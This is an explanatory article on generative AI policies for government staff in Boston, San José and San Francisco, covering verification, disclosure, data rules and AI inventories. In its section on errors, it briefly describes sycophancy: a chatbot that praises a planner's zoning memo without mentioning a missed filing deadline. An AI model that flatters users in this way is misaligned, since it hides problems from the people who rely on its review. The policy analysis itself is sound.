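# What City, County and State Generative AI Policies Require of Public Employees

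## What the policies are and which errors they address

A staff generative AI policy is a government's instructions to its employees about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or code on request, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Public employees use these tools to draft letters and job descriptions, summarize long reports, translate notices and write up meetings. The policy sets out which tools employees may use, what they may enter into them, and what they must do with the output before a resident, a supervisor or a council relies on it.

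Most of these instructions are user-side controls, meaning safeguards that depend on what the employee does rather than on how a company built the model. Purchasing practices partly explain this. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven cities and found that staff can acquire free or low-cost AI without the usual scrutiny of government purchases, because much of that scrutiny applies only above a cost threshold. Staff can start using a chatbot in a browser before the IT department knows about it, and a contract clause can't prevent this. Many policies therefore distinguish enterprise tools, which the government has bought and configured under a contract with data terms, from consumer tools, which are public products that staff use without a government contract.

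### Guideline, policy, ordinance, statute

The documents called "policies" differ a good deal in how binding they are. A guideline is advice from management. An employee who ignores it may still be held responsible for bad work, but she has not necessarily broken a rule. Local AI policies are usually guidelines, according to News From The States' *Cities across US are embracing AI guidelines for local government workers*.

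A binding administrative policy typically comes from the same offices as a guideline (a mayor, a manager or a chief information officer) and needs no council vote. But staff must obey it, and a breach can lead to discipline, as with any other workplace rule. It can also be much stricter than a guideline. The City of Madison's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Interim Policy* (2025) extended a pause on generative AI for official business until the end of March 2026 and allowed new uses only with approval.

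An ordinance is a local law that a city council or county board adopts by vote. It binds the executive as well as the staff, and a chief information officer cannot rewrite it when the technology changes. A statute is a law that a state legislature enacts. It binds the governments it covers even if they have no AI rules of their own, and it need not mention AI. *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), from Coates' Canons at the University of North Carolina's School of Government, gives North Carolina's public records law as an example. Under that law, when an employee uses a chatbot for public business, her prompts and its answers are public records, open to anyone who asks unless an exception applies. A journalist or an auditor may therefore be able to read the chat log, the stored record of those prompts and answers.

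### Boston's guidelines and what replaced them

As ChatGPT spread after OpenAI released it in November 2022, Santiago Garces, Boston's chief information officer, concluded that city staff would use such tools whatever the city did. On 18 May 2023, he published interim guidelines for every city department except the public schools. *City of Boston Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (Garces, 2023) encouraged employees to try the tools and supplied sample prompts for a memo and a job description. Garces compared the technology to autocorrect. If autocorrect changes a word and alters the meaning of a sentence, the writer is still responsible for the text.

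The guidelines had three main headings. The first was "Fact Check and review all content generated by AI", especially for public communication and decisions. Garces explained that this meant researching the model's claims independently. The second was "Disclose that you have used AI to generate the content", in a footer that also gave the model and its version. One of his sample credit lines reads "This text was summarized using Google Bard". He reasoned that disclosure builds trust and may help others catch errors. Under the third heading, he asked staff to keep sensitive or private information out of their prompts.

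Boston was early to issue generative AI guidelines, though perhaps not first. Route Fifty's *Boston looks to boost employee productivity with generative AI guidance* (2023) counted it among the first US cities to do so and reported that Seattle followed soon after, but the City of Seattle dates its own first policy to April 2023, a month before Boston's. San José's later guidelines also require staff to record their use of generative AI. The United States Conference of Mayors' *Mayors AI Playbook* (2026) still links to Boston's guidelines.

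In January 2025 the City of Boston replaced Garces's 2023 guidelines with a binding policy, which it amended in March 2026. Garces had written that policies and standards should eventually replace the guidelines, which invited employees to experiment with ChatGPT and Bard. Employees must now complete training before they get access to the city's tools, and they may use a tool for city work only if it is in the city's AI inventory, a list of the AI systems that a government's departments say they use. The policy also lists things employees "shall not" do with generative AI, including deciding who is eligible for a service or benefit. The general duty to disclose, which was prominent in the 2023 guidelines, does not appear in the policy's main text, which refers staff to separate guidelines for good practice in particular tasks.

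### How many governments have one, and how many employees use the tools

The usual figure for adoption, 9 percent, comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, a survey that ICMA, the association of city and county managers, conducted in April and May 2024. The survey drew 635 responses. Nine percent of the governments had an organization-wide AI policy or strategy, and the governing body had adopted a resolution on AI use in only 0.6 percent. Jordan (2026) also gives 9 percent in *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI*, almost certainly repeating ICMA's result rather than reporting a new one.

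Newer surveys report a much higher share, but they are weaker evidence. Granicus, which sells software to governments, reported in *From policy to practice* that 42.9 percent of government organizations had formal AI policies in 2026. *AI at the Local Level* (Grace, 2026), written for another vendor, Tyler Technologies, reported that 33 percent of 54 municipal officials had a defined policy or framework and another 30 percent were developing one. Officials who answer a software company's questions about AI probably work for governments that are more interested in it than most. NYSAC, New York State's association of counties, surveyed employees of 29 counties for its *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026) and found that 18 counties had AI policies.

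Small governments seem to be behind in adopting policies. In *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026) heard from 35 people, mostly senior staff of Pennsylvania townships and boroughs with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Most had no generative AI policy, although two-thirds used the tools for work at least monthly and more than a quarter used free personal accounts. The sample is tiny and self-selected, as Silva, Schwanke and Ruff point out, but most American municipalities are about this size or smaller. The share of cities and counties with a policy has very likely risen well above 9 percent since 2024, but nobody has measured the increase on a national sample as broad as ICMA's.

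Use by staff is better documented. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) reports Gallup's finding that 43 percent of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 17 percent in the second quarter of 2023. Only 21 percent used it daily or several times a week. Those figures include federal workers. For state and local government alone, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) reports that 46 percent of 2,000 employees surveyed by the polling firm Morning Consult in January 2025 used AI tools in their work. Surveys with narrower or more willing samples find higher use. In the New York county survey, 63 percent of 299 employees used at least one generative AI tool.

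Young also asked whether respondents' departments had policies that prohibit or limit the use of AI tools. Thirty-five percent said yes, half said no, and 15 percent did not know. The 35 percent is not directly comparable with ICMA's 9 percent, because ICMA counted governments and Young counted employees, and a large city with a policy employs far more people than a borough without one. The 15 percent may matter more in practice, since employees who do not know whether a rule exists are unlikely to be following it.

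### The four usual duties

Jordan, Glickman and Panettieri, in *AI in Cities*, reviewed publicly available municipal policies and sorted their contents into six themes, from accountability and transparency to staff training. Some of these are the responsibility of the IT department or the mayor's office. The individual employee's duties are usually to check the output, disclose the use of AI, leave certain decisions to people and protect data.

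A verification rule requires employees to review and fact-check AI output before using it. It is probably the easiest of the four to write and the hardest for outsiders to see being followed. In Young's survey of employees, 42 percent said staff reviewed AI-generated content always or most of the time, and 28 percent said staff rarely or never did.

A disclosure rule requires employees to tell readers, supervisors or affected people that they used AI. Coates' Canons lists cases where such a rule is hard to apply: an internal email, a chatbot draft that the employee then rewrote, and a document that took dozens of prompts. If the rule is vague, employees must decide these cases for themselves and may reach different answers.

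A human-judgement rule bars governments from leaving certain decisions to AI alone. Some governments require a person to review the AI's recommendation. Others ban AI from the process altogether. Boston's staff, for example, may not use generative AI to evaluate job candidates, even to read résumés. Safeguards of either kind seem to be uncommon in personnel offices. Young (2026), in *State and Local Government Workforce Survey Report 2026*, asked public-sector human resource managers which of three safeguards they required: staff review of all AI recommendations on hiring, discipline and the denial of claims; bias testing; and AI training for all HR staff. Seventeen percent required staff review, and 64 percent required none of the three.

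Data rules address a different harm, the leak of confidential information. Garces's test in 2023 was whether the employee would be willing to put the prompt in a public place. Boston's current policy sets limits by type of tool. Staff may put any data into tools the city built, but only data of medium or low sensitivity into approved products from outside companies. These rules don't make a language model's answers more accurate. Keeping its mistakes out of a government's letters and decisions depends mainly on checking, disclosure and human judgement.

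Data rules still matter to that question, mainly because auditors can measure whether staff follow them. In a performance audit, an auditor examines whether a programme or control works, rather than whether the accounts are in order. The auditor can use network records to count the employees who visited an unapproved chatbot, but no comparable record shows whether an employee checked a summary against the report it came from.

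### The errors

Fabrication is false content that a model presents as fact. Boston's policy uses the common name, hallucination, and gives the example of a reference to a nonexistent book, with author, title and page number. A clerk who asks for the legal basis of a parking fine might likewise receive a citation to a section of the city code that doesn't exist. A verification rule suits this error well because the false claim is on the page, and anyone who searches the code can discover the error.

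Omissions, where a summary or draft leaves out material that matters, are harder to detect. For example, an analyst might condense eighty public comments on a new bus stop into a summary that leaves out the only one from a wheelchair user who could not reach the stop. The analyst could check every sentence of the summary and find each one true, but would discover the error only by going back to the comments. Garces saw the problem in 2023 and advised anyone who planned to make a decision from a summary to read the entire document first. The advice is sound, but following it takes much of the time that the summary was supposed to save.

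Bias is a slant for or against some group of people. Young describes a hiring tool that learns from past employees and so treats people with the same education and experience as the best candidates. Fact-checking does little to catch this bias, because each assessment may contain no factual errors. The pattern appears when someone compares many assessments, which an employee reviewing one file cannot do.

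Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. For example, a planner might ask a chatbot to confirm that her memo on a zoning exception is sound, and it might praise the memo without mentioning that she has missed the filing deadline. Neither of Boston's two documents mentions this tendency, but it matters for verification because a busy employee may well check the output by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. Garces's instruction to research claims independently would rule that out, but an instruction only to "review" the output would not.

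Automation bias, the last of these failings, is people's tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, as when a caseworker signs the twentieth AI-drafted letter after a glance because the first nineteen were fine. It can undermine both a verification rule and a human-judgement rule, because both depend on the caseworker's attention. In its current policy, Boston expects employees to "exercise human judgment and critical thinking" in deciding how to use the tools and requires basic training, but it does not call for a second reader or any other routine check on the employee's review.

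## San José: fact-check, cite and record

San José, a Silicon Valley city of about a million people, published generative AI guidelines in July 2023, two months after Boston. Wray (2023) reported in *San Jose's generative AI guidelines include public records reminder* that employees had to cite their use of AI and also record it on an internal form, which Boston did not require. The city revised the guidelines that September and again on 24 April 2025. The latest version, the City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025), still appears to be current, although it advises staff to check for changes every quarter.

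San José's guidelines cover contractors, interns and volunteers as well as staff, and they contain ten baseline rules. Some are really advice, such as joining a working group or using fewer prompts to save electricity. The rules that deal with errors require employees to fact-check AI output, cite AI in some cases and record how they use it.

The guidelines are a little more binding than their name suggests, since users "must follow these rules" in city work. The penalties are in a separate document, the City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024). Employees who break that policy or fail to comply with the city's AI handbook may face discipline up to termination. The City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024) ends with a short passage on generative AI, which links to the guidelines and states that the city follows them. The city could probably discipline an employee who ignored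 the guidelines, but it would have to rely on the policy and the handbook to do so.

### Checking facts against several sources

Employees must "fact check via multiple sources" anything a model writes for them, and they remain responsible for its accuracy. The city accepts official city documents and peer-reviewed journals as sources, but employees should consult a supervisor before relying on a newspaper, blog or dataset. They must cite a credible source, not the AI, for any statement they present as fact. They also can't rely on ChatGPT to find sources, because it may invent them.

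This is a strong rule against fabrication, because an employee who has to find and cite the source herself will discover if it doesn't exist. A supervisor can also see whether a figure in a memo has a source and look it up.

The guidelines do less about omissions. In one of their sample uses, an employee pastes a public document into ChatGPT, asks for a summary and asks whether the text mentions California, cities or San José. The example adds only that she need not cite ChatGPT unless she quotes it. The steps don't include reading the original, which Garces recommended in Boston. To save energy, the city also suggests asking for answers of fewer than 100 words, which may make omissions more likely because a shorter summary has to leave out more.

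The city wants someone fluent in both languages to verify translations whenever possible. If that isn't possible, an employee may open a new chat and have ChatGPT translate the text back into the original language. The city calls this option "suboptimal", which is reasonable because the same model is used for both the translation and the check. If no person has verified the translation, the employee must add a warning in the target language that AI produced it and that it may contain errors.

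### When AI needs a citation

The citation rule for text is much narrower than the fact-checking rule. Staff must cite AI when it generated the entire text, as with machine transcripts and public chatbots, or when the text still sounds more like AI than like the city. According to the guidelines, the second case will typically not apply if the content is edited before release, "as it should be".

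So an employee who does the editing the city expects usually has no duty to tell anyone she used AI. The test is how the text reads, and she judges that herself. She could change the tone of a draft, keep all of ChatGPT's claims and arguments, and not need to cite it, while a colleague who posts an accurate but obviously machine-written paragraph would need to.

One argument for drawing the line here is that the city wants citations to build residents' trust, and a footer on every lightly assisted email might only teach people to ignore footers. But other passages in the guidelines favor wider citation. A sample email to software developers credits ChatGPT in its last line, even though the employee has edited and fact-checked the email. The guidelines also warn that residents can run city documents through AI detectors, though these are unreliable, and that the city's reputation may suffer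 if residents discover the use of AI on their own. An employee who reads the email example will probably cite more often than one who reads only the citation rule.

Staff must always label AI-generated images and video, however much they edit them afterwards, and the label must appear in the image or in every frame of the video. The city worries that a news outlet or someone else may take a picture out of context and treat it as real. Staff may generate a giraffe in a suit for a presentation, but for a picture of the mayor at City Hall they must find an actual photograph. Because the labeling rule has no threshold, anyone who knows that AI made an image can see whether the employee complied.

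### An anonymous form

The usage form takes about a minute to fill in. Staff must submit it when they use generative AI in a way they have not used it before, so an employee who drafts grant applications with ChatGPT reports this once, not for each application. The summary at the front of the guidelines is looser and requires a record of "at least one instance". Someone who reads only the summary could file one form and never file another, even after finding new uses for AI.

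Responses are anonymous, which suits the form's original purpose of finding out what employees were doing. Khaled Tawfik, who heads the city's IT department, told Government Technology in 2023 that governments had missed the chance to learn from their employees' early use of social media, and he did not want to repeat the mistake. Employees are probably more candid when they do not have to give their names, but managers cannot tell whether a particular employee filed a form. San José does not appear to have published a total number of responses, and a total would not show the compliance rate because nobody knows how many new uses staff should have reported.

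Chat logs would be better evidence. Staff must use a work account for generative AI, partly so that the city can keep the records and release them under California's Public Records Act. However, the city lets an office share one account, so the log may show what the office asked ChatGPT but not who asked.

### Two risk questions

How careful staff must be when using generative AI depends on two risks. The first is information breach, the harm that would follow if the prompt became public. A routine email without personal details is low-risk, names and birth dates are mid-risk, and bank account or Social Security numbers are high-risk. The second is adverse impact, the harm that could come from using the output in a decision, task or service. Brainstorming and internal messages are low-risk, official documents are mid-risk, and uses that could deny people due process, such as job evaluations,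 are high-risk.

If the use relates to a city process that can alter someone's rights, freedoms or access to services, the output "should be thoroughly reviewed by multiple users" before anyone finalizes a document or acts on it. A second reader is a sensible guard against automation bias, and Boston's policy doesn't call for one. But San José's guidelines don't specify how many reviewers there should be, whether they should work separately, or whether they should see the material behind the draft, so three colleagues who each skimmed the same polished letter would arguably satisfy the rule. The guidelines also don't require anyone to record that the review took place.

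San José also requires a person to make the actual evaluation of job applicants, employees and bids, though AI may flag key words in a document and turn the evaluator's bullet points into full sentences. Boston's ban on using generative AI even to read résumés is stricter, and it avoids the risk that an evaluator who sees only the flagged words may rely on the software for much of the judgement. San José's AI policy separately bans fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety "with no meaningful human oversight", but it does not define "meaningful".

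The risk labels are confusing because the city renamed them without rewriting everything around them. San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2023) ranked uses as mid-risk, high-risk or prohibited. In 2025 the city changed these to low, mid and high. Both versions classify anything that can alter rights or access to services as "at least high risk". In 2023 staff could go ahead with such uses after a thorough review. In the 2025 version, the high-risk examples appear under the heading "prohibited unless approved by ITD", the IT department. An employee can't easily tell whether she needs several reviewers, the department's approval or both.

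The city also reclassified names and birth dates, which were high-risk in 2023 and are now mid-risk. Both versions bar staff from giving "high-risk information" to a generative AI system until the city has a secure private application, but that rule no longer covers names and birth dates. The ban on entering them probably survives, because the first baseline rule still keeps such data out of tools that the city has not issued, but someone who reads only the risk definitions could miss it.

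### What the city loosened after 2023

Between September 2023 and April 2025, San José kept its labelling rule for images and its requirement to fact-check against several sources. It made most of its other important rules more permissive.

| Subject | September 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Citing AI in text | When a "substantial portion" of the final text comes from AI | When AI wrote all of it, or it still reads like AI |
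| Content of the citation | Name of the tool and confirmation of a fact-check | Sample wording without the tool's name |
| Usage form | Whenever staff choose to use AI for work | Once for each new type of use |
| Non-public information | Ban in all tools | Ban except in city-issued tools |
| Translation | Ban, apart from tests | Permission, with a warning if no person has verified the text |
| Programming | Ban, apart from snippets and low-risk testing | Permission, with review and testing |
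| Evaluating people or bids | Ban | Ban unless the IT department approves |

Some of these changes followed changes in the tools. In 2023 the city banned the use of generative AI for translation because it had no evidence that ChatGPT translated better than Google Translate. By 2025 it had built its own translation assistant from existing translations by San José and other governments. It also began issuing ChatGPT Teams licences in January 2025, which helps explain why staff may now put some non-public information into city tools.

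The looser citation rule has no such explanation. In 2023 the city left "substantial portion" for a working group to define, and in 2025 it replaced the phrase with the test of tone. The new citation and reporting rules require less of employees, although the city describes them as clarifications in its change log. Perhaps the old duties were unrealistic. An employee who used ChatGPT ten times a day would have had to file ten forms a day, and probably few did.

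### A council memo drafted with ChatGPT

The guidelines include sample prompts for a memo to the city council about software for coordinating services at homeless encampments. A housing analyst writing that memo would use a ChatGPT licence from the city, or open an account with her city email address, and check whether her department has its own rules. The memo is mid-risk because it is an official document, but the guidelines also tell staff to treat memos as high-risk and to review and edit them several times.

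Following the city's sample, she gives ChatGPT only public details: the software's purpose, the state of the design and the fact that the council will receive an update. She supplies bullet points for each part of the memo, from the introduction to the next steps, and asks for a draft. The city expects her to research these points herself. She then asks for a conclusion that summarizes the earlier parts. Finally, she adds any non-public details by hand and edits the text, for example changing "citizens" to "residents", the word San José uses.

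Suppose the draft claims that similar software cut response times in another city by 30 percent. The analyst must find a credible source for the figure, and if she can't, she should delete it. The fact-checking rule works in this case. But suppose the conclusion leaves out her warning that the supplier has not agreed to a delivery date. Fact-checking wouldn't reveal the omission, because every statement in the conclusion is true. She would notice it only by comparing the conclusion with her own bullet points, and the city's steps for a memo don't include that comparison.

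She doesn't have to cite ChatGPT, since she has edited the draft and it no longer sounds like the tool. Under the 2023 rules she would very likely have had to add a footnote such as the city's sample, "This document was drafted with support from ChatGPT". If this is her first memo written with AI, she fills in the form. A progress report on software doesn't by itself change anyone's access to services, so she can review it alone. If the memo recommended which encampments should get services first, several people should review it, and she might also need the IT department's approval.

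The council would then receive a memo with sources for its facts and no sign that ChatGPT had drafted it. Her supervisor might not know either. A council member would need the chat log to find out how she had produced the smooth final paragraph that replaced the warning.

### Training results, but no audit

San José has published much more about its training than about compliance with its rules. The city developed its ten-week AI Upskilling Program with San José State University. More than 1,000 employees have completed it since 2024, according to StateScoop's *How San José trained 1,000 city employees*. Fortune (2025) put that number at about 15 percent of the workforce. Route Fifty's *A ‘bottom-up’ and ‘in-house’ approach to AI workforce training gains traction* (2026) reports that the city's next goal is 30 percent by June 2027.

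The results the city reports are mostly time savings. The Office of Mayor Matt Mahan's *San José Announces Graduation of AI Upskilling Program Cohort* (2025) credited the programme with saving more than 10,000 staff hours. Albert Gehami, the city's digital privacy officer, gave StateScoop an estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 hours, based on productivity gains that departments reported. These figures don't measure errors, so an hour saved by not checking a draft would count the same as an hour saved by drafting faster.

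The course also seems to have taught a shorter version of the rules. The City of San José's (2025) slides for a 2025 cohort reduce the guidelines to five points. Fact-checking comes first, but the citation point covers only images, video and audio, and the usage form does not appear. To earn a certificate, participants had to present a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT they had set up for a particular task. The instructors may have explained the missing duties aloud, but an employee who relied on the slides would not know that any text needs a citation.

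No city audit has filled the gap, at least through 2025. The San José Office of the City Auditor's *Status of Open Audit Recommendations as of December 31, 2025* (2026) lists the office's reports over ten years, and none has generative AI as its stated subject. The AI policy requires staff who learn that an AI has caused harm to report it within 24 hours to their supervisor, the privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations. Those reports could eventually show which errors got past the employee's review, but only when someone noticed the harm and recognized that an AI had caused it.

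### The GovAI Coalition and its templates

San José influences other governments largely through the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that share AI policies and contracts. According to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, it began in 2023, when San José asked technology companies how their products handled privacy and data and found them reluctant to answer, as staff in other governments had. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting that November, reasoning that companies would find it harder to refuse them all.

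The GovAI Coalition published its first templates in March 2024 and, in a guide for policymakers, invited other governments to "borrow, edit, and adopt" them. The collection now includes an AI policy, a governance handbook, an AI incident response plan, a vendor agreement and the AI FactSheet, a form where companies give the essential technical details of their products. A small city without an AI specialist can start from these documents instead of writing its own from scratch.

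The GovAI Coalition had more than 850 agencies in August 2025, according to its slides (GovAI Coalition, 2025). *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that it had more than 900 by April 2026, when the San José council voted unanimously to turn it into an independent non-profit. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation is paying for the change, according to ArcaMax.

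The number of governments that have copied the templates is much less clear. The GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* explains that an agency's staff can join by filling in a registration form. The 900 member agencies have therefore not necessarily adopted policies. The Coalition's slides state that members have based their policies on the templates but give no number. Some governments have done so, including Everett, Washington. The Coalition asks members to upload their finished policies to a shared repository, so someone could make a rough count.

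Even a good count would not show how widely San José's duties for individual employees have spread. The templates listed in the slides deal mainly with how a government chooses, buys and oversees AI systems, and they include no separate template for staff guidelines like San José's. A city could adopt all of them and still have to write its own rules on when employees must cite ChatGPT.

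## San Francisco: duties that rise with risk, and a public inventory

San Francisco officials reviewed Boston's and San José's guidelines before writing their own, and they began with a broad duty to disclose. The *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines*, released in December 2023, had three top rules: fact-check AI content, keep sensitive information out of public tools, and "always disclose usage of Generative AI in your output". The disclosure rule applied even to small, private uses, and one sample disclosure reads "FYI, I used ChatGPT to revise this email". Staff also could not hide from colleagues or residents that a tool was transcribing or translating their conversation.

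In July 2025, the *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines (2025)* dropped this duty for internal drafting, so an employee who uses a city-bought tool to draft a memo or summarize a report for colleagues does not have to tell anyone. Employees have more to do than in 2023 if the work is public-facing or sensitive, because the people it affects must receive a notice with set contents.

The city gives no reason for the change, but the likely one is that staff would soon have ignored a line about Copilot at the foot of every internal email. By then the city was offering Microsoft's Copilot Chat to all of them. But without disclosure, colleagues lose useful information. A manager who receives a two-page summary of a consultant's report can no longer assume that the analyst would have told her if Copilot had written it, so she has less reason to ask what it leaves out.

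Consumer tools are an exception. Staff need their department's approval to use one, and they must never conceal that use from coworkers. They should therefore tell a colleague if a draft came from the free version of ChatGPT, but need not if it came from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version the city has bought. That distinction makes sense for protecting data, because the city's contracts restrict what vendors may do with its information, but not for catching errors, which both versions can make.

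The city does not appear to have revised these rules in 2026. In July, the web version of its *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* had the same tiers and duties. A stricter document may be coming. In its *Information & Communications Technology Plan*, the city promised in April to produce an AI policy with "clear requirements for departments" and a citywide AI strategy by the end of the year. The civil grand jury, a panel of residents that examines local government, had asked for the strategy by the end of June.

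### The two tiers

The 2025 guidelines sort permitted uses of city-bought tools into two tiers. The "medium- to high-risk" tier has a single set of duties, so an employee who uses AI to translate a library flyer has the same duties as one who uses it to help decide who gets a service.

| | Low risk | Medium to high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Typical uses | Internal emails and memos, summaries of meetings and reports, code, first drafts | Public-facing text and translations, interview questions for hiring, summaries of policy data, support for decisions on services, enforcement or eligibility |
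| Knowledge the user needs | Familiarity with the material, or with the programming language | "Deep subject-matter expertise" |
| Extra checks | Facts, links and references | Bias, equity and accessibility |
| Disclosure | None | Direct notice to the people affected, and a record in the city's AI inventory |

San Francisco's most distinctive requirement is that staff should use AI to summarize only material they already know. Someone who has read eighty public comments about a bus stop has a fair chance of noticing that the summary leaves out the one from the wheelchair user. San José's staff must check a draft's claims against several sources, which catches invented claims but not omissions.

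People mostly want summaries of documents they haven't read, which is also the problem with Garces's advice in Boston to read the whole document first. Employees also decide for themselves whether they know enough, since the guidelines don't define "deep" expertise or call for a supervisor to confirm it. Whether expertise helps reviewers catch errors is a separate question.

Some uses fit both tiers. Suppose an eligibility worker asks Copilot to summarize a housing applicant's file for her supervisor, who will decide the case. Summarizing documents is low-risk, but supporting eligibility decisions is medium- to high-risk, and the guidelines have no rule for choosing between the tiers. The higher tier is surely the better fit, because the applicant could be denied a home if the summary leaves out a detail. But a busy worker who sees "summaries" in the low-risk list may read no further. If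 she does stop there, neither the supervisor nor the applicant will learn that Copilot was involved.

Translation raises the same problem. San Francisco classifies "improving language access between the general public and City staff" as low-risk, but not translating public-facing content. A clerk who uses Copilot to answer a resident's email in Tagalog could argue that the task belongs in either tier.

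### What the notice contains

The notice must state in plain language, and in several languages, that staff used generative AI. It must also give the tool's name and version, confirm that city staff reviewed the content, and provide a contact for questions, appeals or corrections. The city's template has links for Spanish, Chinese and Tagalog.

The contact information makes this disclosure more useful than Boston's old footer, which named the model and its version. A resident who finds a wrong date in a letter knows where to write, and her message may be the department's first sign that its review failed. The template's phrase "reviewed by City staff for accuracy" is less useful, because it would appear whether the employee spent an hour or ten seconds reviewing the letter.

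Employees also have to work out when they must give notice that they used AI. The body of the guidelines requires notice if AI "substantially contributed" to the work, but doesn't define "substantially". The first-page summary instead requires disclosure whenever AI "contributes" to public-facing or sensitive work. San José had trouble with a similar phrase, "substantial portion", and eventually dropped it.

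A separate passage asks staff to cite AI content that they quote, paraphrase or build into their own work. It recommends Modern Language Association (MLA) style, with a description of the prompt, the developer and the date. The city's example is a ChatGPT answer about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*. Read literally, the passage would also have a press officer cite two sentences kept from Copilot in an announcement, though this kind of citation is better suited to academic papers. The next instruction is more practical. If the tool refers to an article or report, the employee must check the original and cite that, which she cannot do if the tool invented the source.

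The Emerging Technology Team, which wrote the guidelines, followed its own advice fairly closely. In a note in the document, the team credits ChatGPT Enterprise, gives the model and month, and says it reviewed all the content.

### Prohibited uses, and an AI review of the city's laws

Staff may not make deepfakes of anyone, even with a disclaimer, or any image, audio or video that people could mistake for a real person. They may not invent survey respondents or public comments. They may not rely on AI to create official documents or make decisions "without expert human review". In the higher tier, AI should never make the final decision on anything that affects individuals or public outcomes. This human-judgement rule is looser than Boston's because San Francisco's staff may use AI to support a decision about benefits and to draft screening materials for job applicants, as long as a person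 decides.

The last ban is on "relying on AI to review legal or regulatory issues". Unlike the ban on unreviewed official documents, it has no exception for expert review. In 2023 staff could still use the tools to put legal documents into plain language. The ban guards against invented laws and cases, which look convincing to people who aren't lawyers. But "relying" is vague, and could cover any legal question put to Copilot or only answers that nobody checks.

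Before the ban, staff of the city attorney's office had worked with a Stanford University lab to find redundancies in the municipal code with AI (Mission Local, 2026). This led to a 362-page ordinance that cut or changed many reporting duties. It reached the Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's council, in June 2025, according to the unofficial tracker SF Quorum, and the board passed it in July 2026 by seven votes to four. Even under the ban, lawyers who examined each proposed cut themselves would probably not be "relying" on AI. After several supervisors and the board's clerk complained that they couldn't make sense of all the changes, amendments restored some of the duties, including reports on sexual harassment and domestic violence data. An AI system may be good at finding reports that overlap, but whether the city still needs a particular report is a policy question.

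Supervisor Myrna Melgar told the paper that she had relied on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to understand the specific changes. The guidelines cover city "personnel" and don't mention elected officials, so it is unclear whether they bind her. Her situation still shows why the ban is hard to follow, because she had to vote on hundreds of pages and the careful alternative was to read them all.

### Chapter 22J and its 22 questions

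San Francisco went further than Boston and San José by writing its AI inventory into law. In December 2024 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors added Chapter 22J to its *Administrative Code* (2024). Hillary Ronen, who sponsored the ordinance, called its passage "surprisingly easy" in Gazetteer SF's *No one really knows how San Francisco’s government is using AI*. The ordinance responds to a gap in the city's knowledge. Most departments have their own IT units, and in 2024 the central Department of Technology generally did not know which AI products departments were using.

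Chapter 22J requires every department head to report each AI technology the department has bought, borrowed or received as a gift, and to answer 22 questions about it. The supervisors expected vendors to supply the first 16 answers, which cover matters such as the training data, the tool's accuracy, the conditions that make it less accurate, any tests for bias and the level of human oversight. The department would normally answer the last six, which cover matters such as the effects on people's rights and on city jobs, and the steps the department will take to reduce risks.

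The answers could help an employee who has to check a tool's output. Someone who knew that a transcription tool did badly with strong accents would know where to look first. But the questions are about the tool in general. They include how the department monitors adverse incidents, but not how many there have been or whether staff caught them.

San Francisco's inventory has one row for each technology, while San José's usage form covers each new way of using AI. San Francisco's guidelines tell staff to document public-facing and sensitive uses "through the 22J process", but a row for a translation tool would not show which notices staff had translated with it or who had checked them.

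Internal cybersecurity uses are exempt if they do not involve surveillance of the public. So is internal administration, such as transcribing meetings, sorting email, helping programmers and editing text, so long as the tool does nothing else and does not affect rights, staffing decisions or services. Each department appoints a "22J lead", who decides whether its tools qualify. The Committee on Information Technology, made up mostly of department heads, can change both the exemptions and the questions without a vote by the supervisors.

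The city was planning changes to the inventory before it was complete. After the civil grand jury recommended streamlining the questions, the Department of Technology agreed to propose revisions by the end of June 2026, according to the San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *AI Consolidated Responses* (2025). More departments might answer if there were fewer questions, but how much residents would learn from the answers depends on which questions the committee cuts.

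### Does Copilot belong in the inventory?

The Mayor's Office confirmed in August 2025 that San Francisco was making Copilot Chat available to 30,000 employees. It said an earlier pilot with more than 2,000 staff had shown "meaningful time savings", but gave no figure for errors. The 30,000 figure counts employees with access to Copilot, who may far outnumber those who use it.

Shum Preston, a former communications director at the California Department of Justice, argued in an early 2026 opinion article for The Voice of San Francisco that the city had exempted its largest AI project from scrutiny. He wrote that the inventory omitted Copilot, "probably" because of the exemption for internal administration. The city does not seem to have given its own explanation.

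If he is right about the reason, the exemption fits Copilot poorly. It applies to technology that departments use *solely* for internal administration, but the guidelines expect staff to use city-approved tools, of which Copilot is the most widely available, for public-facing text and for support with decisions on services. They also direct staff to record such uses through Chapter 22J. A department could argue that an employee who polishes a press release with Copilot is only editing text, which is one of the exempt examples, but that argument would not cover the case of the eligibility worker and her housing applicant.

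Chat logs could show how staff actually use Copilot Chat, but the city keeps them for only 30 days (90 days for ChatGPT Enterprise), even though the guidelines warn that prompts and answers may be public records. If a resident receives a letter with a false claim in March and asks in May for the Copilot chat behind it, the chat will be gone unless someone saved a copy. An auditor who comes once a year will also find most of the year's chats deleted.

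### How many departments reported

Chapter 22J gave the city until 19 January 2026 to complete the inventory. By Preston's count, eight of more than 50 departments had submitted information. Public Health listed 18 AI systems, including tools that detect strokes and draft discharge summaries. Public Utilities listed a dozen and the police six. According to Preston, Public Works, Planning, Building Inspection and the Department of Technology itself listed none.

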